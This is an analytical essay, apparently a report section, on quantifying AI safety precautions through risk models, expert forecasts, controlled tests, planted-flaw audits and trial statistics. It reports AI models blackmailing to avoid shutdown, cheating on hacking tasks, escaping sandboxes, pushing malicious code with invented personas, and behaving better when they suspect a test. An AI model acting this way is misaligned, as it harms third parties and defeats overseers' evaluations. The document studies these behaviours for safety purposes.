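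Absolute reductions in risk are the right basis for choosing between precautions. Cutting the risk of an event from 20% to 10% prevents a hundred times as much expected harm as cutting the risk of an equally harmful event from 0.2% to 0.1%, although both precautions halve the risk. Relative reductions are more useful for applying an estimate to a new situation, because a safeguard that stops two-thirds of attacks may still stop two-thirds when attacks become more common.

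How much a precaution reduces the risk also depends on the length of the period. If the annual risks in the epidemic forecast stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 11.8% without the safeguards and 3.9% with them, a difference of nearly eight percentage points.

### A pathway with three steps

A pathway model breaks a harm into the events that have to happen before it occurs. Take an AI agent that might copy its weights to a computer outside the company. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it makes such an attempt in a given year. Detection misses 30% of attempts, and a limit on outgoing data fails to stop 50% of those that detection misses. Then:

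risk = 10% × 30% × 50% = 1.5%

If better detection missed only 20% of attempts, the risk would fall to 1%, half a percentage point lower than it is now. Without any detection, the risk would be 5%, so the existing detection already lowers it by 3.5 points.

The value of the detection upgrade depends on the company's other precautions. If engineers had already improved the data limit so that it failed only 10% of the time, the upgrade would lower the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is still a reduction of a third, but it is only 0.1 percentage points.

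Credit is hard to divide between precautions because their separate effects can't simply be added. With neither detection nor the data limit, the risk would be 10%. Detection alone would bring it to 3%, and the limit alone to 5%. A company could truthfully report that detection by itself lowers the risk by seven percentage points and that the limit by itself lowers it by five. Those figures add up to twelve points, which is more than the original risk, while the two precautions together lower it by 8.5.

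One solution is the Shapley value, which averages what each precaution adds over every order in which the company could have introduced them. Detection gets 5.25 points and the limit gets 3.25, which add up to their combined effect of 8.5 points. This is a fair way to share credit for past work, but a company deciding what to do next should look at what each option would add to the precautions it already has.

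Some precautions increase each other's value. In the model, someone stops every attempt that detection catches. If staff instead dismissed 20% of the alarms, as OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed one before the Hugging Face break-in, 44% of attempts would get past this stage and the risk would be 2.2%. Upgrading the detector would then cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.5, while getting staff to act on every alarm would cut it by 0.7. A company in this position should get staff to act on alarms before it buys a better detector.

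### How nuclear engineers rank components

Nuclear engineers use pathway models with thousands of components, and they have developed importance measures to show which ones matter most. Birnbaum importance is the risk if a component is certain to fail minus the risk if it is certain to work. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the component is certain to fail divided by the present risk. In the example, training the agent not to make attempts can count as a component too:

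| Precaution | How often it fails now | Risk if it always failed | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attempts | 10% | 15% | 15 points | 10 |
| Detection | 30% | 5% | 5 points | 3.3 |
| Limit on outgoing data | 50% | 3% | 3 points | 2 |

Birnbaum importance measures how sensitive the total risk is to each step's failure rate. Detection has an importance of five points, so each percentage point off its failure rate lowers the total risk by 0.05 points, and cutting the rate from 30% to 20% lowers it by half a point. The same ten-point cut for training would remove all the risk, but it would require training that never fails. Birnbaum importance doesn't account for how hard an improvement is to make.

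It also stays the same however good the component already is, whereas risk achievement worth rises as the component improves. If detection missed only 3% of attempts, the total risk would be 0.15%, and losing detection would multiply it by 33. A company therefore has more to lose by neglecting a precaution that works well.

A related measure, risk reduction worth, divides the present risk by the risk if the component were perfect. It is informative only when there is more than one pathway, because a perfect barrier on a single pathway always brings the risk to zero. Suppose there is also a 0.5% risk that an employee carries the weights out. Simply adding this to the 1.5% risk from the agent gives a total of 2%. Perfect detection of the agent's attempts would leave 0.5%, so detection has a risk reduction worth of four.

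*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report by Vesely, Davis and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended the two ratios for different jobs. Risk reduction worth helps engineers choose improvements, and risk achievement worth helps them decide which equipment they most need to keep reliable. An AI company could easily neglect the second job, because a monitor that has worked for a year may look like an obvious way to save computing power.

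These measures can also justify relaxing the requirements for components that contribute little, which Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists as one of their uses. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* notes that different measures give different insights, and that an expert panel makes the final decision about which equipment is important.

The panel is worth keeping because importance measures usually change one component at a time, so they can miss a common cause such as a stolen password. An intruder who used a stolen password to switch off both detection and the data limit would raise the risk to 10%, far more than the table shows for losing either one. The model includes this risk only if someone thinks of it and adds it.

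### When people disagree about how hard alignment is

Two people can agree on exactly what each precaution does and still rank them differently. Suppose that alignment might be easy, medium or hard, and that a developer is considering two precautions. Precaution A, perhaps better audits, halves the risk if alignment is medium. Precaution B, perhaps a workable plan for a halt, cuts the risk from 90% to 60% if alignment is hard. All the numbers here are invented:

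| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 30% | 50% | 20% | |
| Risk of catastrophe with neither | 1% | 20% | 90% | 28.3% |
| Risk with A | 1% | 10% | 90% | 23.3% |
| Risk with B | 1% | 20% | 60% | 22.3% |

Precaution A saves five points and B saves six, so B is slightly better. If someone instead gives the three cases chances of 45%, 50% and 5%, A still saves five points, but B saves only 1.5. With these effects, A is better whenever the medium case is more than three times as likely as the hard one.

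Amodei and Lifland disagree in this way about how long safety work will take. They could agree on every risk in the table and still recommend different precautions. Evidence about how difficult alignment is might resolve their disagreement, but more evidence about how well A works would not.

The example also shows how much that evidence is worth. A developer that can adopt only one precaution and does not know the difficulty does best with B, which saves six points on average. If it knew the difficulty, it would choose A in the medium case and B in the hard one, and would save 11 points on average. Knowing the difficulty is therefore worth five points, as much as A itself, provided the answer comes in time to act on it.

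### Risk models built for AI

Engineers have used pathway models on a large scale since a 1975 study of American reactors. They could do so because they could list most of the ways a reactor's parts fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can make such a list for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended ways. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they found no consensus on which model structure suits which AI risk.

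*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) deals with the lack of data by using bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, place the harm's likelihood and severity in bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. A report card then combines the estimates.

Estimating a risk as a band avoids false precision, but wide bands are a poor way to measure a precaution. If one band ran from 0.1% to 1%, a precaution that cut a risk from 0.8% to 0.2% would leave it in the same band, while a much less useful one that cut a risk from 1.1% to 0.9% would move it down a band.

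The most detailed attempt to produce actual numbers concerns cybercrime. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method for turning scores on AI tests into estimates of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same basic form:

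expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The researchers first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident reports, case studies and reviews by security experts.

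Experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range, and said how confident they were in that range. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses.

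Estimating these factors takes a lot of work. Nine cybersecurity experts each made up to 50 estimates for a single model, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. For all nine models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists.

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when a model multiplies its factors. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. In some cases, the increase in risk was more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones.

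The simulated estimates implied that, compared with no AI, the best AI of October 2025 increased losses from seven of the nine attacks and reduced them for the other two. The reductions arose partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the highest losses and so lowered the average. This second effect comes from the method and isn't evidence about crime. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

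The models are more useful for working out where a precaution might help. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across all nine attacks, so a measure that works well against one attack may do little against another. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, so the gap between losses with and without AI is about the most that controlling access could save. An estimate of what a particular classifier saves would also have to account for the chance that attackers get past it or switch to another company's model.

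Treating the factors as independent can hide part of a precaution's benefit. The cybercrime models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. If a defence halved the chance of success and half the attackers then gave up, losses would fall by three-quarters, but the models would show a fall of only half. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and that most current models assume none are.

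As an alternative, they describe a Bayesian network, which represents defences and attackers' abilities as connected parts of one diagram. It can show how a precaution affects several things at once and estimate the chance that harm passes a set threshold. But a single part that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions may need 1,024 probabilities, and the basic version can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other.

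A very uncertain model can still give a useful comparison. In the three-step pathway, suppose each number could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The risk could then be anywhere from about 0.2% to 12%. Yet a detector that misses a third fewer attempts cuts the risk by a third at both ends of that range. This is enough to choose between two detectors, though it wouldn't help a company choose between better detection and a precaution against an unrelated danger.

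### Asking experts

Most of these models rely on expert judgement, and the experts' answers depend heavily on what they are asked. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a GovAI survey in which 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed with practices such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities.

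The survey was useful in 2023, when it was unclear which practices had any support. But it asked only whether companies should adopt a practice, so someone who expected audits to prevent half of all catastrophes and someone who thought they might occasionally help could both strongly agree. It also didn't ask what each practice would add to the others. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds a statement, and the researchers suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement.

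Lower agreement doesn't show that a practice is less effective, either. One of the least popular statements was that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing ones. Holding back such models would be a bigger sacrifice for companies than publishing an alignment strategy, which nobody opposed, but it might also prevent more harm.

Later surveys dealt more directly with how well precautions work. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how effective they thought various measures were. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts for probabilities. They used a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

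The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. This meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did so first for a world in which companies and governments continued as they were, then for one with "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks:

| Risk | Continuing as now | With pragmatic efforts | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
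|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 points | 58% |

The experts thought these efforts would reduce the risk from competition and the risk from dangerous capabilities by about the same number of percentage points, but that the proportional reduction would be larger for competition. These reductions can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, a race between companies could lead to the release of a dangerous model, which someone might then use in a cyberattack.

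The study is less useful for choosing a precaution. Saeri and colleagues described the efforts only as pragmatic and cost-effective, to avoid suggesting a particular budget, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests while another imagined a licensing law. They did not ask which measures would work. The biorisk forecast is easier to act on because it specified the safeguards.

### How accurate the forecasts are

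Forecasters have made large mistakes about AI and biology, in both directions. Most participants in the biorisk study expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete three basic tasks involved in making a virus. Only 5.2% did, a slightly smaller share than among novices who had just the internet.

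Virologists, who know most about such work, had the highest median forecast, at 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, had the lowest, at 16%. The groups were small, so these results are weak evidence about whom to ask for forecasts, but they are better evidence that people shouldn't treat a high test score as a measure of practical danger.

The forecast that safeguards would save 0.85 points a year applies only if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the models in the trial seem to have been far from doing so. If there were a 20% chance of AI that capable by 2028, this case would contribute 0.17 points to the expected saving, and milder cases would add some more.

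The forecasters also estimated how the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 would change if a repeat of the trial found that more novices succeeded. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These estimates lie close to a straight line, which would put the risk at about 0.2% if no novices with AI succeeded. This suggests that most of the 0.3% comes from other causes, such as laboratory accidents, which the forecasters also counted. A classifier that blocks novices' questions about viruses can't reduce that part of the risk, but better laboratory safety could.

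## Testing whether a precaution works

Forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the virus trial, and without the trial nobody would have known. Developers can test many precautions in much the same way, but the method is less reliable when failures are very rare or when a model can recognise a test.

### What a good test needs

Suppose a company has built a monitor to stop its coding agents from using credentials without permission. It switches the monitor on for a month and counts ten such incidents. The company can't tell from that count alone whether the monitor works, because without it there might have been 200 incidents, or the same ten. To find out, the company has to run agents on similar tasks with and without the monitor, and assign the tasks at random so that the harder ones don't end up mostly in one group.

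The test also has to count something close to the harm, such as how often the agents use the credentials. Alarms are easy to count, but a monitor can raise hundreds of them without stopping the agents.

The engineers will have designed the monitor around incidents they knew about, so it will probably do better on those than on new ones. Someone else should write the test cases and keep them from the engineers until the monitor is finished. OpenAI's check of its new safeguards in July 2026 did not meet this standard, because it re-ran situations in which the model had already misbehaved.

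The people who judge the result should gain nothing from a pass. A team that needs a pass to launch its product may repeat a test because it dislikes the result, or decide afterwards that a worrying number is acceptable. It helps to write down in advance what would count as failing. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity tests lack such a standard. Scores rise with each model, and Anthropic decides they are not yet high enough to matter but doesn't tell readers what result would have changed its mind.

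In one of those biology exercises, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. They were guessing how they would have done without the model, whereas the virus trial measured how novices did without one by giving some of them only the internet.

### Safety scores that followed capability

A test can meet most of these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely the models' scores on popular safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, correlated with their capability scores.

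Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. For example, more capable models tend to do better on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, partly because they know more. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". Other benchmarks did not show this pattern, and more capable models did worse on one that counted knowledge useful for making weapons as a danger.

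The remedy is to compare two models of similar capability, one with the precaution and one without. Some newer tests also measure behaviour that doesn't simply improve with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five models hacking tasks with clear rules. All five broke the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thought the details of each model's training mattered a great deal.

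Five models are too few to settle that, and the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. But the researchers were right to look at what the models did, because when asked about their rule-breaking, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test can badly mislead once a developer trains on similar cases. It describes Anthropic's work on a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, these models sometimes did serious harm to protect their goals, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

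Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so neither could have read about them there. The researchers trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different material, then put each copy through three dilemmas that offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misconduct:

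| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

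In the advice conversations, a person is tempted to break a rule and the AI helps them think it through. The AI has no tools and takes no action, so these conversations look quite unlike the test. They worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about 1/28 as much text.

The two approaches produced different results in a separate automated audit, which tests a model in a much wider range of situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct there. The model trained on advice had the best overall result.

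Suppose that a model misbehaves in 22% of the situations where it might, and that the rate is the same in dilemmas like those in the test, which make up 2% of these situations. If training cuts the rate in those dilemmas to 1% and changes nothing else, the test will show a 95% improvement, but the overall rate will fall only to 21.6%. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

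Something similar happened with a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training, also scored zero. A developer with only the blackmail test would have thought the two models equally safe, but in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

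The researchers also removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. To produce the advice conversations, Claude wrote a question, improved it, drafted an answer and then rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Skipping the improvement to the question raised the misconduct rate only to 2%, which could be chance, while skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%. Without that comparison, Anthropic might have credited the whole procedure with an effect that came almost entirely from the final rewrite.

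In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, they found that the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This check matters because developers usually do much more training after this step, and a precaution that works when tested midway may no longer work by the end.

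These results come from Anthropic's staff testing the company's own methods, mostly on its small and medium-sized models. The audit also covers a limited range of situations. Like Bowman's bumpers, the audit will become less reliable if the company keeps using it to choose training methods.

Writing about Anthropic's models in December, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some training carried over and some didn't, so a developer shouldn't assume that a new method will carry over because an earlier one did.

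### Finding flaws that someone planted

An audit is a precaution too, and one that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed a problem. Researchers can learn which is more likely by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists use because they are easy to study.

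In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the best-known exercise of this kind. They gave a model the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even if users would dislike it. They did this partly by training it on invented research reports about the graders' biases. One supposed bias was toward recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

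Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the model had acquired it. Three teams found the aim. They could examine the model's weights and training data, and they searched the data, tried to provoke odd behaviour and used tools to read the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim.

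This is good evidence that outside auditors need more than chat access, though with only four teams, some of the difference could be due to skill. The task may also have been too easy, because the training data contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited. A flaw that arose by accident might not be described in the training data.

Later in 2025, Anthropic had AI agents attempt the same audit. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended the idea in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked.

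An AI investigator examined these models with different sets of tools. The most useful tools had other models write a wide variety of questions for the model being tested. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that relied only on the model's answers. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the investigator at all, so a tool needs to be tested with whoever will use it. Behaviours planted through documents were easier to find than those planted through examples.

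The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about how much inside access helps, but they tested different auditors, and in the 2025 exercise the training data may have helped more than seeing the model's internal activity.

Planted flaws also let developers estimate the chance that an audit misses a misaligned model, which they need to know to use Bowman's bumpers. If auditors miss six of 40 planted flaws, the best estimate is 15%, and the true miss rate for flaws of that kind is probably between 6% and 30%. The rate for natural flaws could be higher, because nobody knows how closely the planted ones resemble them.

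### When a model suspects a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* quotes Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and would "generally behave unusually well" afterwards.

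Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows more evaluation awareness than earlier Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic measured it. An investigator reviews each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

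UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a much higher figure, reporting that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute used its own tests and counted cases in which the model thought of this possibility, while Anthropic counted cases in which the thought affected what the model did.

Neither figure shows whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. As cheema points out, Anthropic published almost nothing about this, although readers need this information to adjust the other results.

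Researchers may also be missing some of the models' awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its suspicions into words, and Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than UK AISI's researchers expected. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI.

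A model can also behave worse because it thinks a situation isn't real. In a July 2026 test by UK AISI, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model did things outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

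Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning. If this fully explained the model's behavior, the test would exaggerate how willing it was to harm people. But UK AISI found that the model often carried on after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people with no part in the test.

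### Two explanations for a fall from 39% to 3.1%

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The tests included more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

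With that many scenarios, chance could move the last figure by a little under one percentage point in either direction, so it can't explain the fall. (It could easily explain the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3%.) Better training may have made the model less willing to break out. Alternatively, the model may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests and behaved well for that reason. If a is the share of scenarios in which it suspects a test, then:

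measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. A measured rate of 3.1% would then be compatible with very different behaviour the rest of the time:

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Rate of misconduct in the others |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
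| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

If Anthropic's 43% applied to these scenarios, awareness could hide only a little misconduct, and most of the improvement since Mythos 5 would be real. With UK AISI's 96%, the test would put almost no upper limit on the true rate. Both figures come from other tests, and a model that briefly considers the possibility of a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, so 78% is far too pessimistic as an estimate. But the result depends heavily on awareness, which therefore needs to be measured in the same scenarios as the misconduct.

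A comparison between two other models supports the training explanation. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, 36% and 35%, but Opus 5.5 broke out in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Differences in awareness, at least as Anthropic measures it, can't account for that gap. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better after the July incident because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

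Researchers could start by comparing how the model behaved in scenarios where it suspected a test with how it behaved in the others. This comparison is easy but can mislead, because the most contrived scenarios may also be the most tempting.

A better method is an experiment in which researchers find the pattern of internal activity that occurs when the model suspects a test, suppress it, and run the same scenarios again. If the rate stayed near 3%, that would support the explanation that training lowered it. If it rose back towards 39%, that would suggest the model had behaved better because it suspected a test. Researchers should also suppress an unrelated pattern just as strongly, to check whether any interference with the model makes it behave worse.

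*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work of this kind by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet, in which a simple method of changing the model's internal activity worked better than complex ones. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Mythos Preview, the model's behaviour became slightly worse. Suppressing it in Opus 4.7 increased deception by more than it had in earlier models. Test awareness was therefore improving those models' test results somewhat. Anthropic could settle much of the argument about Mythos 5.2 by publishing the same experiment on the sandbox scenarios.

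Evidence from real work would help too. Anthropic already reviews transcripts of internal use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. It has also replayed the July incident, starting several models from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of its replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs. Replays hold the situation constant and start from something that happened, although a newer model might recognise a replay too.

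### How many clean trials are enough

Even if a model behaved the same in tests as elsewhere, testing could establish only so much about rare failures. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so np is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) and:

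p ≈ 3/n

300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that people use a million times a day could still fail 100 times a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If a developer runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, it has 30,000 results, but the model may do the same thing in all 100 runs of a scenario. In that case the developer has learned only as much as it would from 300 trials, and can claim only that the failure rate is below 1%. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks partly fit this pattern, since the model always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

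Finally, the trials have to represent real use. Evaluation awareness threatens this condition, and running more trials doesn't help. If a model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, it could pass a million tests and still have any failure rate in real use.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini explained why testing cannot establish very high reliability. They considered systems such as aircraft controls, which were meant to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take over three centuries.

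They also showed that a clean record gives little assurance about the future. Suppose someone initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half. So if a model passes 30,000 trials, someone who knows nothing else about it should give it about even odds of passing the next 30,000.

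Anyone who wants more confidence than that must start with good reasons to expect few failures. For conventional software, these might include a simple design, a mathematical proof or a long record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could usually support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours, especially for a new design. AI developers have less such evidence because nobody designs a model's behaviour line by line, and developers soon replace each model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1. In that time, the company could run 30,000 trials at about 430 a day, but the three million needed to bound the failure rate at one in a million would require nearly 43,000 a day.

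Comparing two rare failure rates takes even more trials than bounding one. If a precaution halves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 470,000 trials with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the precaution halves a rate of 39%, the developer needs only about 80 of each. A developer can therefore learn much more from each trial by creating situations in which failures are common, as Anthropic did with its weakened sandbox, or by testing the separate steps of a pathway model. To turn the result into a real-world failure rate for a safety case, the developer also has to estimate how often agents meet such situations in ordinary work, and it can do that only by keeping and searching records of that work.

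## Costs, rivals and compliance

A precaution can pass every test and still fail to make the world safer. Developers may skip it because it costs too much, or trust it and take bigger risks elsewhere. It may also slow a careful developer so much that a careless one gets ahead.

### When one developer's caution raises the total risk

Suppose a careful company and a careless one are racing to build a dangerous system, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on which of them builds it first. The careful company is considering a precaution that would halve its own risk but also reduce its chance of winning:

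| | Careful company's chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Risk if the careless company wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither takes the precaution | 60% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Only the careful company takes it | 40% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Both take it | 60% | 5% | 15% | 9% |

If the careful company acts alone, it can truthfully report that it has halved its own risk, but the total risk has gone up by two percentage points. To state the condition for this, let p be the careful company's original chance of winning and Δp the amount by which the precaution lowers it. Let c be the company's risk with the precaution, Δc the reduction from its earlier risk, and r the rival's risk. Acting alone raises the total risk when:

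Δp × (r − c) > p × Δc

The left side is the harm from letting the careless company win more often, here 20% × 25%, or five points. The right side is the benefit of being safer when the careful company would have won anyway, 60% × 5%, or three points. The precaution would be worth taking if it lowered the careful company's chance of winning by less than 12 points, or if the rival's risk were only 12%, which would reduce the left side to 1.4 points.

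A company that cites its rivals as a reason to skip a precaution should be able to say how much of its lead it would lose by taking the precaution and how much more dangerous those rivals are. Competition is a weak reason to reject a short delay. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic lost almost none of its lead through its six-week delay.

In this example, only the winner can cause a catastrophe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies, any of which could cause a catastrophe that ruins them all. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company that speeds up finishes sooner and is more likely to win the market, but it ignores the danger it adds for its rivals.

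A racing company accepts another month of delay only if slowing down would remove at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the three companies' joint profit would require a reduction of only 0.25 points. Most of the difference comes from competition for the market.

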